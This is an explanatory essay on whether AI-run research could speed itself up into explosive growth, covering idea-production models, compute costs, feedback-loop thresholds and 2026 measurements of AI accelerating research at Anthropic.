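A hundred researchers who start on the same day achieve less than one researcher would in a hundred times as long. The exponent λ in the idea production function measures this penalty for parallel research. Besiroglu and colleagues use a value of 0.4 for the effect of adding researchers, in line with their survey of earlier estimates. At that value, a hundredfold increase in research effort multiplies discoveries by only 6.3.

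For a given r, a low λ delays the acceleration but leaves the long-run growth rate unchanged. Suppose AI takes over all research with an effort equal to today's human total, and that effort then grows tenfold a year. With r at 0.32 in both cases, technology would grow as follows:

| Year | λ = 1 | λ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 2% |
| 2 | 33% | 5% |
| 3 | 86% | 13% |
| 4 | 106% | 27% |
| 5 | 109% | 49% |

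By the third year, there would be several hundred times as much research as today, but with a strong penalty, technology would be growing at only 13 per cent a year. A thousandfold increase in research effort would produce far less than a thousandfold increase in the rate of discovery, at least for the first few years.

Faster thinking helps avoid the penalty, because a researcher who thinks 20 times as fast can finish one piece of work before starting the next, without duplicating anything. The Planned Obsolescence post suggests that 2 billion AI workers at human speed could instead be 100 million at 20 times human speed. Either workforce does a hundred times as much thinking as today's researchers. With λ at 0.4, the slower one makes 6.3 times as many discoveries as people do, and the faster one makes about 38 times as many (20 × 5^0.4). This holds only if every part of research speeds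 up, but a cell culture doesn't grow faster when the biologist thinks faster. The factor of 20 comes from comparing writing speeds, about 800 words a minute for a model and 40 for a person, and the model may have to write much more than the person to reach the same idea.

Copies could also duplicate one another's work more than people do, because they share the same training and, as the comparison by Chen and colleagues suggests, a narrower range of motives. Suppose a field has 1,000 promising ideas and each copy picks one at random. A hundred copies would find about 95 different ideas, and 1,000 copies about 630. Ten thousand copies would find nearly all 1,000, but nine-tenths of their work would be repetition.

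However, a company that runs 10,000 copies of an AI can see what all of them are doing and assign each a different idea. Human scientists in competing laboratories often keep their plans secret, so they can't avoid duplicating some of each other's work. It is therefore uncertain how much λ would rise or fall with AI researchers, and nobody has measured it for large groups of them.

The evidence from scientists who use AI tools is mixed. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) cites two studies. In a study of papers published between 1980 and 2025, Hao and colleagues found that natural scientists who adopted AI published about three times as many papers, while the range of topics shrank by nearly 5 per cent. Hill and Stein found that after AlphaFold2, an AI system, predicted the structures of proteins, basic research grew on proteins whose structure nobody had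 known, compared with those that researchers already understood. A tool can thus draw scientists towards neglected subjects if it supplies what research on them lacked.

### What each copy costs

Copying a model costs almost nothing, but running the copy takes chips and electricity. Erdil and Besiroglu roughly estimated that the hardware for one AI worker would cost about $15,000 at 2023 prices, assuming that the human brain performs about 10^15 operations a second and that software could be as efficient as the brain. The estimate could easily be wrong by a large factor, because nobody knows how much computing a human-level researcher would need.

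Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that Nvidia's newest chips could have produced between 500 million and 20 billion tokens a second at the end of 2025 if all of them had run Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model with about a trillion parameters. A token is a fragment of text, on average about three-quarters of a word. These chips made up about 40 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity. The lower figure is for tasks in which the model has to use some 128,000 tokens as context, which is often necessary in long research projects.

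If each copy of Kimi K2.6 ran at 35 tokens a second, the minimum speed in Epoch's calculation, the chips could run between 14 million and 570 million copies at once. The low estimate is below the world's 20 million researchers, but each copy would write roughly 40 times as fast as a person and never stop. Kimi K2.6 isn't a human-level researcher, and a model that was might need more computing power. Still, the world may already have enough chips to run an AI research workforce comparable in size to the human one.

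Those chips have other uses, however. Epoch estimates that the world's capacity to run a model of fixed size is growing by a factor of 3.4 a year, while several imperfect indicators suggest that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year. If demand outgrows supply, prices rise, and AI researchers have to compete for chips with people who use AI to write emails or code.

Current prices are also substantial. By Epoch's figures, $300 buys about 5 million tokens of output from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. At that price, one copy writing 35 tokens a second continuously costs about $66,000 a year, comparable to a researcher's salary. The 100 million fast workers in the Planned Obsolescence calculation would cost $6.6 trillion a year, roughly a fifth of American GDP. Kimi K2.6 costs about a fifth as much as Claude Opus 4.7. If the price of a given level of performance keeps falling even threefold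 a year, the $66,000 annual cost would drop to about $2,400 in three years. Cost is therefore more likely to delay a very large AI workforce than to prevent one.

### How growth models represent creativity

The idea production function has no separate term for creativity. Its input is the number of researchers, each assumed to produce discoveries, so an AI system with human-level creativity adds to that number. Some economists have modeled in more detail how people invent things, and their models differ on what would happen if machines could do it too.

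Martin Weitzman's 1998 theory of recombinant growth treats new ideas as combinations of old ones. Edison, for example, combined his light bulb with the layout of a gas distribution network to plan electric lighting for homes. Bazzichi and colleagues explain that Weitzman compared the process to plant breeding, in which every successful hybrid can be used in further crosses. The number of possible combinations therefore grows very quickly. A thousand ideas form about 500,000 pairs. If one pair in a hundred yields a useful new idea, that adds 5,000 ideas, and the resulting 6,000 form about 18 million pairs.

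In this theory, the world never runs short of possible ideas, and growth eventually depends on how many combinations people have the resources to examine and develop. AI with human-level creativity could help examine them. Cheap copies of it could speed up growth a lot if examining a combination mostly takes thought, but much less if it mostly takes prototypes and clinical trials, because the copies would then be adding to a supply of possibilities that was already too large to use.

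A different limit is that researchers have to learn what others have already discovered before they can add to a field, and the amount to learn keeps growing. Benjamin Jones described this in 2009 as the burden of knowledge. According to Mi and colleagues, he found that researchers now train for longer, specialise more, rely more on teams and reach their most productive years later. If a scientist retires at 65, finishing training at 30 instead of 25 reduces their research years from 40 to 35, a loss of one-eighth.

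AI with human originality would largely escape this burden. Developers would still have to train each new model on a growing body of knowledge, but they would do so once for all copies, whereas every human scientist has to learn the field individually. One model can also know many specialities at once. In the idea production function, the burden of knowledge is part of β, the exponent for diminishing returns, so removing it would raise both r and research effort. It is unclear how much of β comes from the burden and how much from researchers making the easier discoveries first. If removing the burden cut β by a quarter, r would rise from 0.32 to 0.43, and a tenfold yearly increase in research effort would make technology grow by 167 per cent a year instead of 109. Of the four accounts of creativity, this one is the most favourable to machines.

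Bazzichi and colleagues ask whether AI would make research bolder. In their model, firms choose how far apart the ideas they combine should be. Distant combinations succeed less often but add more to knowledge when they succeed. AI performs a share of the research tasks and helps most with distant combinations. In the baseline without AI, an attempt to combine ideas one unit apart succeeds 37 per cent as often as the easiest kind of attempt. This rises to 72 per cent when AI does nearly all the tasks. The model also includes a penalty for parallel research, so four times as many firms make only twice as many discoveries in the baseline.

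A firm that succeeds earns monopoly profits until a rival overtakes it. Bold discoveries open up opportunities for rivals, who also have AI, so the firm may not keep its lead for long. This can make firms more cautious. In the baseline simulation, firms attempt bolder combinations as AI's share of tasks rises to about 80 per cent, then retreat to safer ones. Knowledge still grows faster throughout, because discoveries come more often. In a simulation with different parameters, where bold discoveries help rivals more, boldness peaks when AI does about 25 per cent of the tasks. Knowledge growth peaks at about 70 per cent, after which more AI slows it.

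People always do some of the research in this model, so it does not cover the case in which machines can replace human inventors. It comes closest when AI's share is near 100 per cent, where the results of the two simulations differ on whether more AI speeds up growth. The numbers are illustrative, so the model shows only that a slowdown is possible. It also assumes that the price of AI rises in step with knowledge, as wages do, so AI always costs the same fraction of what labour costs. This excludes much of the argument that cheap copies of AI would speed up progress. Firms in the model retreat from bold research because they compete for profit, so the same need not happen in a public laboratory. Under most realistic conditions in the model, society would gain from bolder research than firms choose.

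The model by Mi and colleagues is the least favourable to machines because its AI only condenses knowledge for human researchers to use. The amount each researcher has to absorb equals the stock of knowledge divided by the level of AI. As that amount grows, output per researcher first rises and then falls, because people have few ideas when they have too little material and are overwhelmed when they have too much.

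On a steady path, the amount to absorb stays constant, so knowledge can grow only as fast as AI improves. Technology grows at m/ν, where m is the yearly improvement in AI and ν, a number no greater than 1, measures how much each advance in technology adds to the stock of knowledge. If AI improves by 2 per cent a year and ν is 0.8, technology grows by 2.5 per cent. The growth rate of computing capacity can't simply be used for m, because the solution requires m to be lower than the rate at which people discount the future, usually a few per cent a year.

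Faster progress in AI always raises long-run growth in this model, but it can make each researcher less productive. Mi and colleagues call this the AI trap, in which society has to put more people into research to get the faster growth. AI may discard information that looks irrelevant but would have proved useful later. For instance, engineers designed grooves for space shuttle runways, and others later used the same idea to make roads safer in the rain.

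Mi and colleagues leave AI that helps with the creative stage to future research, but their equations suggest that its effect on growth would depend on how much knowledge the machines could absorb. Machines that could originate ideas would add to the number of minds in that stage, which the model otherwise limits to the human population. If they could absorb any amount of knowledge without losing productivity, the model's main limit on growth would disappear. But if too much knowledge overwhelmed them as it does people, their extra discoveries would soon accumulate faster than AI could condense them, and long-run growth would return to m/ν even with a billion additional inventors.

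## Under what conditions would research by AI keep speeding itself up?

In the examples so far, the AI workforce's own research did not affect how fast that workforce grew. If AI systems also did the research that makes AI better and chips cheaper, each advance would enlarge the workforce available for the next one. This is the loop in Good's intelligence explosion. But each advance also uses up some of the easier improvements, so the loop speeds up only if the workforce grows faster than the remaining problems get harder.

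In the simplest version, the number of chips is fixed and AI systems do all the research on their own software. Let S be the level of the software, measured by how many researchers' worth of work the chips can do with it. Then

dS/dt = S^(1−b)

where b measures how much harder progress gets as the software improves, after counting the extra research that better software does. Suppose S starts at 1 and initially grows at a rate of 100 per cent a year. The solution is S^b = 1 + bt, or S = e^t if b is zero, which gives three kinds of path:

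| b | S after 1 year | S after 1.9 years | S after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 36 |
| 0 | 2.7 | 6.7 | 22,000 |
| −0.5 | 4 | 400 | infinite since year 2 |

When b is 0.5, better software improves itself faster, and the yearly gain rises sixfold over the ten years. But the software is 36 times better by then, so its growth rate falls from 100 per cent a year to 17 per cent. Good's premise, that better machines can design better machines, holds in all three rows, but only the last row shows an explosion.

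Research effort in the idea production function is now S itself, so the equation becomes dS/dt = S^λ × S^(1−β), and b equals β − λ. b is negative when λ is larger than β, that is, when r, the returns to research, is above 1. One per cent more research effort then yields more than 1 per cent better software, which supplies more than 1 per cent more research effort. At the economy-wide r of 0.32, each percentage gain would lead to a smaller one, and the loop would fade out.

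Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that models of this kind describe an explosion of AI labour rather than intelligence, because the AI researchers become more numerous but not cleverer. Ord regards such models as something of a lower bound, since AI systems could also use their research to make themselves more capable.

### When more people meant more ideas

For most of history, human population growth followed a similar loop. More people had more ideas, some of those ideas helped farmers grow more food, and more food kept more people alive. Ord summarises a 1993 study by the economist Michael Kremer, who found that over the past million years the population's growth rate had been roughly proportional to its size. When such a population doubles, its growth rate doubles too, so the next doubling takes half as long. Infinitely many doublings then fit into a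 finite time, which is explosive growth in the strict sense.

In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve of this shape to two thousand years of population estimates. The curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026, according to *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026). It doubles every time the time left before that date halves. From 3 billion people in 1960, it rises to 6 billion in 1993 and 12 billion in early 2010. The actual population was about 5.6 billion in 1993 and 7 billion in 2010.

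The loop broke because families had fewer children as they grew richer, so extra output no longer produced extra inventors at the old rate. AI could restore that link, because a company could spend its income on chips to run more AI researchers. This is why long-run history interests people who study AI. David Roodman, for instance, has fitted a similar curve, with random shocks added, to estimates of world output over the past 12,000 years.

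The economist Robin Hanson describes the same history as a few long eras of fairly steady growth, under hunting, farming and industry, each far faster than the last, rather than a smooth acceleration. Estimates of the world's population and output for dates like 5000 BC are too rough to easily distinguish a smooth curve from a few jumps. If Hanson is right, growth can still speed up enormously, but the cause may be rare changes in how people live, and the number of minds at work may matter less than Kremer's model implies.

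### Automating part of research, or all of it

Buying AI researchers fully restores the loop only if they can do the whole job. Aghion and colleagues modeled the case where AI can do only part of it, so machines do the automated research tasks and people do the rest. They assume the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below one, which they consider the natural case and which makes every task essential. With an elasticity above one, research would not require people, and accumulating machines would produce explosive growth even without further automation.

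If machines' share of research tasks rises once, from 40 to 60 per cent, and then stays there, technology grows faster for a while but eventually returns to its old growth rate. This happens because the tasks left to people increasingly limit progress as machines become more plentiful.

Growth can stay higher if automation never stops. Aghion and colleagues consider a case where machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year. The same number of researchers then works on fewer and fewer tasks. With an elasticity of one half and abundant machines, halving the number of human tasks makes research four times as productive, because each remaining task gets twice as many people and half as many tasks hold up the rest. If machines take over 5 per cent of the remaining tasks each year, effective research effort grows by about 10 per cent a year with no new researchers.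 At an r of 0.32, technology would grow at a steady 3.2 per cent a year, which is more than double the 1.4 per cent that people have managed but not an explosion.

Full automation removes the human limit. The research equation becomes

dA/dt = K × A^(1−β)

where K is the stock of machines doing research. Better technology raises output, and part of that output buys more machines. Aghion and colleagues multiply the growth rate of technology by the growth rate of machines and find that the product is proportional to A^(1−β). If β is below 1, the product keeps rising as technology improves, so growth accelerates. They prove that it does so quickly enough to reach infinity at a finite date.

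For the economy as a whole, an r of 0.32 implies a β of about 3. With β that high, even fully automating research doesn't produce an explosion as long as production still needs workers. Trammell and Korinek's model of automated R&D describes this case.

Aghion and colleagues also found that an explosion doesn't always require full automation. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is exactly one, automating a large enough share of them is enough. With a β of one half, automating half the tasks in both production and research puts the economy well past the threshold. With a β of about 3, reaching the threshold requires automating roughly three-quarters of the tasks in both.

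### Following AI labour around the loop

The returns to research differ widely between fields. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) therefore models a network of research sectors that improve one another. In the model, AI does a share f of the tasks in each of four activities: software research (fS), hardware research (fH), research on all other technology (fA) and the production of output (fY).

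The amount of work that AI can do, or AI labour, depends on how many chips companies buy, how good the chips are and how good the software is. The conditions for acceleration become clear if you follow 1 per cent more AI labour around the loop:

- Software research effort rises by fS per cent, which improves software by fS × rS per cent.
- Hardware research effort rises by fH per cent, which improves chips by fH × rH per cent.
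- Other technology improves by fA × rA per cent. Output rises by more than that, because a richer economy also builds more ordinary capital such as factories. Dividing by labour's share of income, 1 − α, accounts for this.
- In production, AI does the work of people in a fraction fY of the tasks, which eventually raises output by fY per cent.

If companies spend a constant share of output on chips, 1 per cent more output buys 1 per cent more of them. The four effects therefore add up to the next increase in AI labour, and growth becomes explosive if

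fY + fS·rS + fH·rH + fA·rA/(1−α) > 1

If the sum is 0.8, the initial 1 per cent leads to a further 0.8 per cent, then 0.64 per cent and so on. The rounds add up to 5 per cent, and then the boost ends. If the sum is 1.3, each round is bigger than the last, and the acceleration sustains itself.

The software and hardware terms form the technological feedback loop, in which better technology speeds up the research that improves technology. The output terms form the economic feedback loop, in which higher output pays for more machines and research. The term for other technology contributes to both loops, since that technology comes from research and raises output. The sum of the two loops has to exceed 1, but neither has to do so alone.

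Davidson and colleagues set rS at about 1, rH at 5, rA at 0.32 and labour's share of income at 0.6. The condition becomes fY + fS + 5fH + 0.53fA > 1, which gives the following results:

| What AI does | Sum |
|---|---|
| 13.3% of the tasks in all four activities | 1.0 |
| 20% of hardware research, nothing else | 1.0 |
| All software research, nothing else | about 1.0 |
| All production, nothing else | 1.0 |
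| All research on other technology, nothing else | 0.53 |
| Half of software research, 5% of everything else | 0.83 |
| All software research, 5% of everything else | 1.33 |

Thirteen per cent is surprisingly low, mainly because hardware contributes 5 of the 7.53 points that full automation of everything would give. Automating a fifth of chip research would have as much effect as automating all software research. The production row corresponds to the economy of self-reproducing machines in Trammell and Korinek's simplest version, which grows very fast but at a constant rate. Adding even slight automation of research would make its growth explosive.

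A threshold such as 13 per cent refers to a share of all the work in an activity, not just the coding. In hardware research, that work includes building equipment, running test wafers through a factory and finding out why they failed. A task counts towards the threshold only if AI can do it without a person, because work that needs a person can't expand with the supply of AI labour.

### How far the threshold could move

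All these estimates of r come from human research, some of it decades old. Chip research has relied on shrinking transistors, which can't continue for ever, and Ord adds that it has needed rising amounts of capital as well as labour. If future chip research pays off less well, the threshold rises as follows:

| Returns to hardware research (rH) | Automation needed in all four activities | Automation needed in hardware research alone |
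|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13% | 20% |
| 2 | 22% | 50% |
| 1 | 28% | 100% |
| 0.32 | 35% | not enough at any level |

Even if chip research became as unproductive as research in general, AI would have to do only about a third of all tasks. By contrast, doubling rA to 0.64 has little effect, lowering the threshold from 13.3 per cent to 12.4 per cent.

For software, the main difficulty is that estimates of rS disagree. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects estimates of 0.83 for computer chess, about 1.2 and 1.3 from two studies of computer vision, and 1.89 for language models. If the chess estimate is right, software research can't cross the threshold alone even if AI does all of it, but if the language-model estimate is right, automating 53 per cent of it would be enough. The ranges around these estimates are wide, and three of the four include values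 above and below 1.

The condition also omits inputs that nobody can make more of, such as land. Suppose land receives 5 per cent of all income and ordinary capital receives 35 per cent instead of 40. Full automation of production then contributes 0.92 to the sum instead of 1. Machines that only build more machines would therefore be slightly below the threshold, and their growth would gradually slow as land became scarce. But the threshold for automating all four activities would rise only from 13.3 to 13.5 per cent, because most of the acceleration comes from research. A small fixed factor is therefore a weak objection to growth that relies mainly on better technology. Land would matter more if its share of income rose as everything else became plentiful.

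The condition's most serious weakness is that it treats each f as a fixed number. This is correct only if the elasticity of substitution between tasks is exactly one. If it is lower, extra AI labour adds less and less. Suppose AI does half the tasks in a field of research, the elasticity is one half, and AI labour initially equals human labour. One per cent more AI labour then adds 0.5 per cent to research. When AI labour is a hundred times human labour, another 1 per cent adds only about 0.01 per cent. The effective f has fallen from 50 per cent to 1 per cent, although AI still does half the tasks. An economy could therefore cross the threshold and drop back below it. Davidson and colleagues find that such bottlenecks don't overturn their result if automation advances fast enough.

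### Cheaper AI labour and fewer human tasks

How fast is fast enough? Tadepalli answers this question for AI research on a fixed number of chips with a fixed number of human researchers. The model separates two kinds of progress. Efficiency is how much research AI gets out of each unit of computing power, on tasks that it can already do. Capability is the share of research tasks that it can do at all. (Doing a task better counts as efficiency in this model.)

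If only efficiency improves, AI labour becomes abundant, but the tasks still done by people limit how productive research can become. With Tadepalli's elasticity of 0.61, unlimited AI labour on half the tasks would make research about six times as productive as it is with people alone, and on 90 per cent of the tasks, about 370 times. If only capability improves, the same chips are spread over more tasks, so each task gets less computing power. A laboratory with 1,000 people and chips that do the work of another 1,000 can never get more than 2,000 researchers' worth of work, even if AI can do nearly every task.

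A self-sustaining acceleration therefore requires both kinds of progress to outpace the rising difficulty of research, and a surplus of one can't make up for a shortage of the other. Tadepalli measures each by a returns ratio similar to r, which has to exceed 1:

- For efficiency, the ratio is 1.07. The efficiency of AI systems has improved about 2.5-fold a year, while the research staff behind it has grown about 2.4-fold a year.
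- For capability, it is 3.45. Tadepalli infers this from the growing length of the software tasks that AI can complete, counting only the part of that growth that came from better software.

Both ratios are above 1, but efficiency is only slightly above it. Either could be below 1, because the 95 per cent ranges are 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and 0.60 to 8.22 for capability. Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of plausible inputs, and both ratios exceeded 1 in 49 per cent of them. That figure is not the probability of an explosion, because the inputs span published estimates that are noisy and come from different periods. A more informative result is that efficiency was the lower ratio in 80 per cent of the draws. In this model, the cost of AI labour is more likely to stop the loop than the tasks that AI can't yet do.

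That finding depends heavily on how fast efficiency has improved. The estimates Tadepalli uses range from about 9 per cent a year to more than threefold. The lowest excludes gains that appear only when companies also train larger models. Using that estimate alone would reduce the efficiency ratio to about 0.1 and rule out this kind of explosion. Tadepalli also leaves out the computing power needed for experiments, which could itself be a bottleneck. But the model holds the number and quality of chips fixed, and software and hardware together might sustain the loop even if software alone could not.

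### Why the threshold does not fix a date

Davidson and colleagues ran a simple simulation, calibrated to trends in AI progress, in which AI does all software research and 5 per cent of the tasks elsewhere. The sum in their condition is then about 1.33, and the model reaches a singularity within six years. But the condition establishes only that growth will keep accelerating, not how quickly. If the sum is just above the threshold, the acceleration could take centuries to become noticeable.

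The software equation shows why. When b is negative, S becomes infinite after a time of 1/(|b| × g), where g is the initial growth rate. Li and colleagues take an example from a September 2026 working paper by Alan Chan and others, which has central estimates of 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, so b is −0.39. If software initially improves at a pace that would double it every 4.5 months, S becomes infinite in about 17 months. Values of −0.039 and −0.0039 for b are also past the threshold, but with them it takes 14 years and 139 years.

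The same r can give very different dates. Duplicated work should keep λ below 1, well short of Chan's 1.40. If λ is 0.4, as Besiroglu and colleagues use, and β is reduced in proportion, r is still 1.39, but b is only −0.11 and the time to infinity rises from 17 months to nearly five years.

These equations also assume that each improvement takes effect at once, but an AI company has to design, train and test a new model before that model can help build the next one. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time and shows that it largely determines whether growth can be explosive in the strict sense, meaning that it reaches infinity at a finite date. If each generation takes at least three months, only a limited number fit into any period. Each adds a finite amount, so the total stays finite however large the improvements are. Growth can be explosive in this sense only if generations get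 shorter so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite time.

Ord illustrates this with a model that Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. AI researchers run on computers and work on making computers faster. The first doubling of speed takes two years. The researchers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and speed becomes infinite after four years. If designing and manufacturing a new generation of chips always takes at least three months, the doublings instead take 24, 12, 6 and 3 months, and then 3 months each. Growth accelerates for nearly four years and then settles at sixteenfold a year.

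In a rough path that Ord considers plausible, progress speeds up as machines replace people in the loop, continues at a constant machine pace once the rounds of improvement can't get any shorter, and levels off as AI approaches some limit. The rounds differ greatly in length. An AI system can rewrite the software tools around it in seconds, better training methods take months, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades. The fastest loops cover only a small part of what makes AI better at research, so they would probably soon run out of improvements if the slower ones made no progress.

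Progress could still be fast. Li and colleagues add a fixed delay between making an improvement and using it, and they prove that any such delay prevents the singularity in their model. Yet with a delay of three months and an r of 1.39, the logarithm of the software's level eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. At that rate, software that was 100 times better than at the start would be 10,000 times better 6.4 months later, and 100 million times better after another 6.4 months. Ord notes that even a constant tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of progress every year.

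Chance adds to the uncertainty about timing. In the main model by Li and colleagues, which has no delay, improvements arrive at random intervals. Randomness doesn't change the threshold, which stays at an r of 1, but it spreads out the date. With the values from Chan's paper, the spread depends on the size of each improvement:

| Size of each improvement | Average time to singularity | Range covering 90% of cases |
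|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.7 months | 15.5 to 17.9 months |
| Doubling | 19.0 months | 9.7 to 31.9 months |
| Tenfold | 25.2 months | 6.9 to 57.0 months |

These figures illustrate the mathematics and are not forecasts. Uncertainty about r matters more than chance does. Li and colleagues use a range for r of roughly 0.7 to 2.1, which gives a 74 per cent probability that r is above 1. Even if r is above 1, the singularity has a 15 per cent probability of being more than five years away and a 7 per cent probability of being more than ten. The average waiting time is infinite, because r may be so close to 1 that research hardly accelerates.

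It would also be hard to tell from early data which path the world was on. Ord gives the example of an AI system whose growth rate rises from 10 per cent a month to 20 and then 30. This looks explosive, but the system would never reach infinity if the pattern continued. Li and colleagues calculate how long an ideal observer would need to distinguish steady from accelerating progress with a 5 per cent risk of error. The observer sees every improvement and already knows the starting pace and how strong any acceleration would be. If each improvement is 1 per cent, the observer can decide after about 6.6 months, with ten months left on average. If each improvement is a doubling, the observer needs 17 months and has fewer than two left.

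## Is AI research speeding itself up now?

AI is already speeding up AI research, but according to the best public estimate, from September 2026, the effect was still too weak to sustain itself. That estimate relies on poor data, and newer evidence suggests the effect is growing. AI research is the first field in which anyone can try to measure this feedback, because AI companies track how capable their models are, how much computing power they use and how many people they employ.

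### A test with three terms

Cunningham and colleagues follow an improvement in AI once around the loop. They start with algorithmic efficiency, which rises when developers need less computing power to train a model of a given ability. Matching OpenAI's GPT-2 of 2019, for example, took about 700 times less training time by 2026. Better algorithms make models more capable, more capable models add to research effort, and extra effort finds better algorithms. The strength of the whole loop is the product of its three links:

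return to research × gain in research effort per unit of capability × gain in capability per unit of algorithmic efficiency

As with other feedback loops, the acceleration can sustain itself without extra people or chips only if the product is above 1.

The first term is r for AI algorithms. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, and Cunningham and colleagues use that growth rate. Staff numbers and computing power for experiments have also roughly tripled each year, so r is about 1.

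For the third term, Cunningham and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. A comparison of many models suggests that tripling the computing power used for training adds about 7 points. They assume that tripling algorithmic efficiency does the same. In the units of their formula, this makes the third term 6.5.

The second term therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that one more point on the index must raise research effort by more than about 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, two successive Anthropic models, differ by one point.

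Nobody has measured the second term directly, so the paper makes a rough estimate. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. There was no clear evidence then that AI made programmers faster, and a 2025 trial by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that it slowed experienced open-source developers down. By April 2026, Anthropic's staff were reporting that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain spread evenly over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point (ln 4 / 16 = 0.087), well short of 15 per cent.

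Multiplying the three terms gives 1 × 0.087 × 6.5, or 0.56. To reach the threshold over the same 16 points, Anthropic's staff would have had to become almost twelve times as productive.

A loop below the threshold can still speed up research a lot. At a strength of 0.5, every 1 per cent improvement eventually becomes 2 per cent, so the feedback could double the pace of progress. But progress would still depend on companies adding people and chips, and it would slow down if they stopped.

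### How the estimate could be wrong

The fourfold gain is probably too high, because it comes from people judging their own productivity. METR (2026) reviewed a survey cited in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that the survey provided little evidence about overall risk. METR criticized the sample size and the wording of the questions, among other things, and noted that people have difficulty judging how much AI helps them. In METR's own survey of technical workers, published in May 2026, people reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold gain over 16 points would reduce the second term to 0.04.

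Even an accurate estimate of how much faster staff work would overstate the gain in research effort, because research also needs computing power for experiments. If people work four times as fast with the same number of chips, research effort rises less than fourfold.

Counting code avoids self-reports but has a similar problem. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic that the company's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In a post about this figure on the forum LessWrong, Kwa considers what would happen if each piece of code needed a fixed amount of other work, such as deciding what to build. If engineers used to spend half their time coding, even instant coding could then only double their output. An eightfold rise suggests that they now also write code that would not have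 been worth the time before, and such code probably adds less to research than the rest.

However, the estimate may already be out of date. It spreads the gain evenly over 16 points, but later points have probably added more than earlier ones. Cunningham and colleagues note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If Anthropic's productivity had doubled over just the last four points, the second term would have been 0.17 over those points, which is above the threshold. Favaro and Clark also compared Claude's decisions about AI research with those of human researchers. Claude models released in 2025 made the better decision half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64 per cent of the time in April 2026.

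The first term is uncertain too. Anson Ho of Epoch AI has estimated that algorithmic efficiency across the whole process of making a model improves tenfold a year, not threefold. If research effort still triples, r is about 2.1 and the threshold for the second term falls to 0.07. The same fourfold gain would then be enough for self-sustaining acceleration.

In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. The share must have started at 1 per cent or less, since it can't exceed 100 per cent. This increase has two opposite effects on the test. One effect is to strengthen the second term, because a better model adds more to research when AI does more of the work. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates implying that one extra point on the index has about the same effect as running 15 to 30 per cent more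 copies of the model. If a company spends 10 per cent of its research budget on running AI, a point therefore adds only 1.5 to 3 per cent to research effort. Even with the higher estimate, a point would add 15 per cent only if AI took up more than half the budget.

But the same increase means research effort has been growing faster than the estimate assumes. If effort grew sixfold a year while algorithmic efficiency still tripled, r would be about 0.6 instead of 1, and the threshold for the second term would rise to 0.25.

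Returns from running more AI may also diminish quickly. In an experiment that METR published in July 2026, AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model, after people had already made it much faster. The agents found their first improvements cheaply, but their progress almost stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. People's returns fell much more slowly, and each extra 1 per cent of speed cost them roughly $2,500.

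### The speed-up that METR observed

The most detailed evidence on actual progress is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

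Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's version of the Epoch index have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. The 95 per cent range for this ratio is 1.5 to 2.8.

The result depends on which models METR includes. Different analyses of the data give anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times. With models from all developers, the figure is only 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once and then continued at its old rate, but that unreleased internal models rule this out.

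According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. If so, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its old level (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). Outsiders can't check this guess because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

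A loop with a strength of about 0.5 could produce a 1.9-fold pace, and Anthropic was still adding people and chips during the period, so the pace does not show that the loop has passed the threshold. But the finding makes the lower self-reported gains harder to believe. Many observers had expected a smaller speed-up; Mowshowitz notes that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

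### What Anthropic expects

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes the threshold for AI-driven acceleration in Anthropic's safety policy. One way to meet it is with a model that could replace all of the company's research staff at a competitive cost, which Anthropic says it is not close to having. The other is to "observe or expect" as much progress in one year as would normally take two. AI must plausibly be responsible for a substantial part of the increase, and the trend must seem likely to bring further acceleration. This second route requires the pace of progress to double, which is a lower bar than a loop strength above 1.

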